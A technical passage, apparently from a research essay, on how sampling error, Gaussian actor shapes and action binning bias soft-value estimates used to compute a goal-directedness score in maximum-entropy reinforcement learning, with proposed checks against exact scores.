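A relative variance of 10 is not extreme. If the weights for different joints are independent, the total $v+1$ is the product of $v+1$ for each joint. A robot with eight joints and a relative variance of only 0.35 per joint therefore has a total relative variance of $1.35^8-1\approx10$. If the relative variance is 1 per joint, the total is $2^8-1=255$, and keeping the bias at 0.1 nats takes about 1,275 samples per decision.

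The weights usually become more uneven as $\beta$ rises, because a few good actions dominate the average. Cheng, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Flow Models for Offline Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, prove an upper limit on the squared error of a method that learns soft values from a fixed dataset. The part that comes from sampling actions is proportional to

$$\frac{\exp(4\beta\,Q_{\max})}{M}$$

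apart from factors that depend on the size of the dataset, where $Q_{\max}$ is an upper limit on the soft values. When $\beta\,Q_{\max}$ is 5, the exponential is about $5\times10^8$, and when it is 10, about $2\times10^{17}$. No one could draw that many samples, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful for a competent policy. The actual errors are probably much smaller, but the experiments report only returns, which don't show how accurate the soft values were.

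### How current methods estimate soft values

Soft Q-learning and SAC train a *critic* that estimates soft values and an *actor* that chooses actions. Soft Q-learning uses the estimate $\hat Z$ above, with the actor as the sampling density $q$. SAC instead averages $\beta Q-\log\mu$ over actions drawn from the actor $\mu$. Chao, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning via Energy-Based Normalizing Flow*, report that soft Q-learning works well with 32 samples and SAC with one. They also prove that, for the same samples, SAC's estimate is never higher than soft Q-learning's.

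Soft Q-learning's estimate approaches the critic's soft value as the number of samples grows. SAC's does so only if the actor matches the critic. Suppose the critic has learned the right values for the 80% mouse, but the actor still tosses a coin. The correct value of $\beta V$ is $\log2.5\approx0.92$. SAC's estimate averages 0.69, which is just the entropy of the coin toss, since the average reward is zero. Putting this into the formula for known-utility MEG gives

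$$0.69\times0.6-0.69+0.69\approx0.42$$

instead of 0.19. More samples wouldn't help.

The soft value is the highest total of reward and entropy bonus that any policy can achieve. Measuring it with a policy that hasn't finished training therefore gives an underestimate, which makes the formula overestimate the score. Many implementations also train two critics and use the lower of their estimates, because learned values tend to be too high. This helps train policies, but if it makes the soft values too low, it inflates the score further.

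Using the actor's own log-probabilities for the recorded actions is safer, because the actor's probabilities add up to one. However, SAC's actor is usually a Gaussian, and the soft-optimal policy may have a different shape. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bidirectional Soft Actor-Critic* that SAC aims for the Gaussian closest to the soft-optimal policy but often doesn't reach it. In their simplest test, the target was itself a Gaussian, and 8,000 rounds of gradient descent still failed to match its mean and spread. Better settings could presumably solve such a simple problem, so the result is mainly a reason to check an actor before trusting it. Zhang and colleagues instead estimate the target's mean and variance by numerical integration, one action dimension at a time, and use gradient descent only to refine the estimates, which raised returns by up to 30%.

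The shape of the actor's distribution can also inflate the score. When a robot can pass an obstacle equally well on either side, the soft-optimal policy splits its probability evenly, but a Gaussian actor will often settle on one side. If the studied robot always goes left, an actor that settles on the left scores about $\log2\approx0.69$ nats more than the soft-optimal policy, while one that settles on the right does very badly. Someone who trains ten actors and keeps the best will almost certainly end up with one that goes left. Choosing the highest score from several runs is therefore safe only with exact soft values. With Gaussian actors, averaging the ten actors' probabilities would be fairer because it roughly restores the even split.

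Chao and colleagues replace the Gaussian with a *normalising flow*, an invertible network that transforms random noise into actions and gives their exact probability densities. The same network provides $Q$, $V$ and the policy, so the normalising constant can be computed without sampling. In a small environment with four goals, they compared this exact constant at the starting state with sampled estimates from the soft Q-learning and SAC formulas. The errors of both estimates shrank only slowly as the number of samples grew.

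MEow performed about as well as SAC on most of five simulated bodies and better on the two most complex ones, though it took about 2.3 times as long to train. Its normalizing constant is exact only for the network's own estimate of $Q$, which may still be wrong. MEow also got higher returns when it always took its most probable action than when it sampled. Always taking the most probable action is fine for controlling a robot, but computing the score requires the full distribution.

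### Continuous actions and the choice of bins

Even with exact soft values, the score isn't well defined for continuous actions, because MacDermott and colleagues assume that every variable has a finite number of values. Replacing probabilities with densities requires a bounded range of actions, since no uniform distribution exists on an unbounded one.

Suppose a policy can apply any force between −1 and 1 to a joint, and it applies zero on average, with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma=0.1$. The uniform density is ½. A predictor that matches the policy perfectly scores

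$$\log2-\tfrac12\log(2\pi e\,\sigma^2)\approx1.58$$

nats per decision. Reducing the noise tenfold adds $\log10\approx2.30$ nats, and so does every further tenfold reduction. A deterministic policy would score infinity if a predictor could match it exactly.

Dividing the range into equal bins gives these scores in nats per decision, again with a perfect predictor:

| Number of bins | Noisy policy ($\sigma=0.1$) | Policy that always applies the same force |
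|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 1.42 | 2.30 |
| 100 | 1.58 | 4.61 |
| No bins (densities) | 1.58 | Infinite |

With two bins, the noisy policy looks completely random because it pushes each way half the time. Once the bins are much narrower than the noise, narrowing them further hardly changes its score. The deterministic policy's score keeps rising with the logarithm of the number of bins, so it depends on the precision of the measurement as well as the policy. Researchers should report it for several bin sizes.

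Binning only partly solves the problem of the normalising constant. Eight joints with ten bins each have 100 million possible combined actions, too many to sum over at every decision. A Gaussian actor that treats the joints as independent makes the probability of each bin easy to calculate, but the Gaussian may again have the wrong shape.

### Checking estimates against exact scores

Researchers can measure these errors in small environments. CliffWorld is a natural starting point because its known-utility scores are exact. A researcher could replace soft value iteration with SAC or MEow and compare the resulting estimates with the exact scores, keeping the true reward so that a failed search couldn't explain any difference. An error of 1 nat would hardly matter for the optimal policy, which scores 37.8, but it would be a serious problem for the policy that takes 10% of its actions at random,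 which scores 2.4.

The next step is to enlarge the grid, since exact calculation remains practical even for large environments. With a million squares, four actions and 1,000 steps, soft value iteration takes about four billion updates for each $\beta$, which an ordinary computer can handle. The researcher could also give the deep method an image of the grid instead of coordinates and still compare its estimate with the exact score.

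Continuous actions need a different test. If the next state is a linear function of the current state and action, plus Gaussian noise, and the reward is quadratic, the soft-optimal policy is exactly Gaussian and its soft values have a formula. A researcher can therefore check the estimated log-probabilities against the exact ones, although accurate estimates in this system wouldn't show that a Gaussian actor is also accurate in environments with obstacles.

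The test policies should cover a wide range of $\beta$ and include policies without a goal, such as the one that presses arbitrary buttons. A method that is accurate for competent policies but gives 50 nats to an aimless one would be dangerous to rely on. The results should also show whether each estimate is too high or too low, because errors in opposite directions could cancel in an average. If the error stayed near 0.01 nats per decision as the grid grew from 40 squares to a million, one could have some confidence in a score of 193 nats over 1,000 decisions in a slightly larger environment. If the error grew steadily with the grid, the method would need improving before anyone used it on a large network.

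A score from held-out runs should be reported with an interval, but the usual interval covers only the variation between runs. For a policy that makes 1,000 independent choices like those of the 80% mouse, the standard deviation of the score is about 17.5 nats per run, so 100 runs would give a 95% interval of 193 ± 3.4. If a sampled normalising constant added 100 nats to every run, the centre of the interval would move to 293 but its width would not change. Researchers should therefore train several predictors independently and report how much their scores vary, along with the errors measured in the largest environment with an exact answer.

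One check still works when no exact answer is available. Since the soft value is the highest total of reward and entropy bonus that any policy can achieve, every policy $\mu$ sets an upper limit on the score for a given reward and $\beta$:

$$n\log|A|-H(\mu)+\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}_\pi[R]-\mathbb{E}_\mu[R]\big)$$

For the 80% mouse and a coin-tossing $\mu$, this limit is 0.42 nats, while the coin toss's log-probabilities give a score of zero. The true score, 0.19, is between the two, and both approach it as $\mu$ gets closer to soft-optimal. If the score from the log-probabilities exceeds the limit by more than sampling error, it must be an overestimate for that reward and $\beta$.

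The two numbers can agree without being accurate, because a perfect imitator makes both equal to the ceiling. Trying other policies as $\mu$ addresses this, because any policy with a higher total of reward and entropy bonus lowers the limit. For the network with the arbitrary buttons, the imitator gives a limit of 2,890 nats, but a policy that presses buttons at random lowers it to zero if the best reward is the same everywhere.
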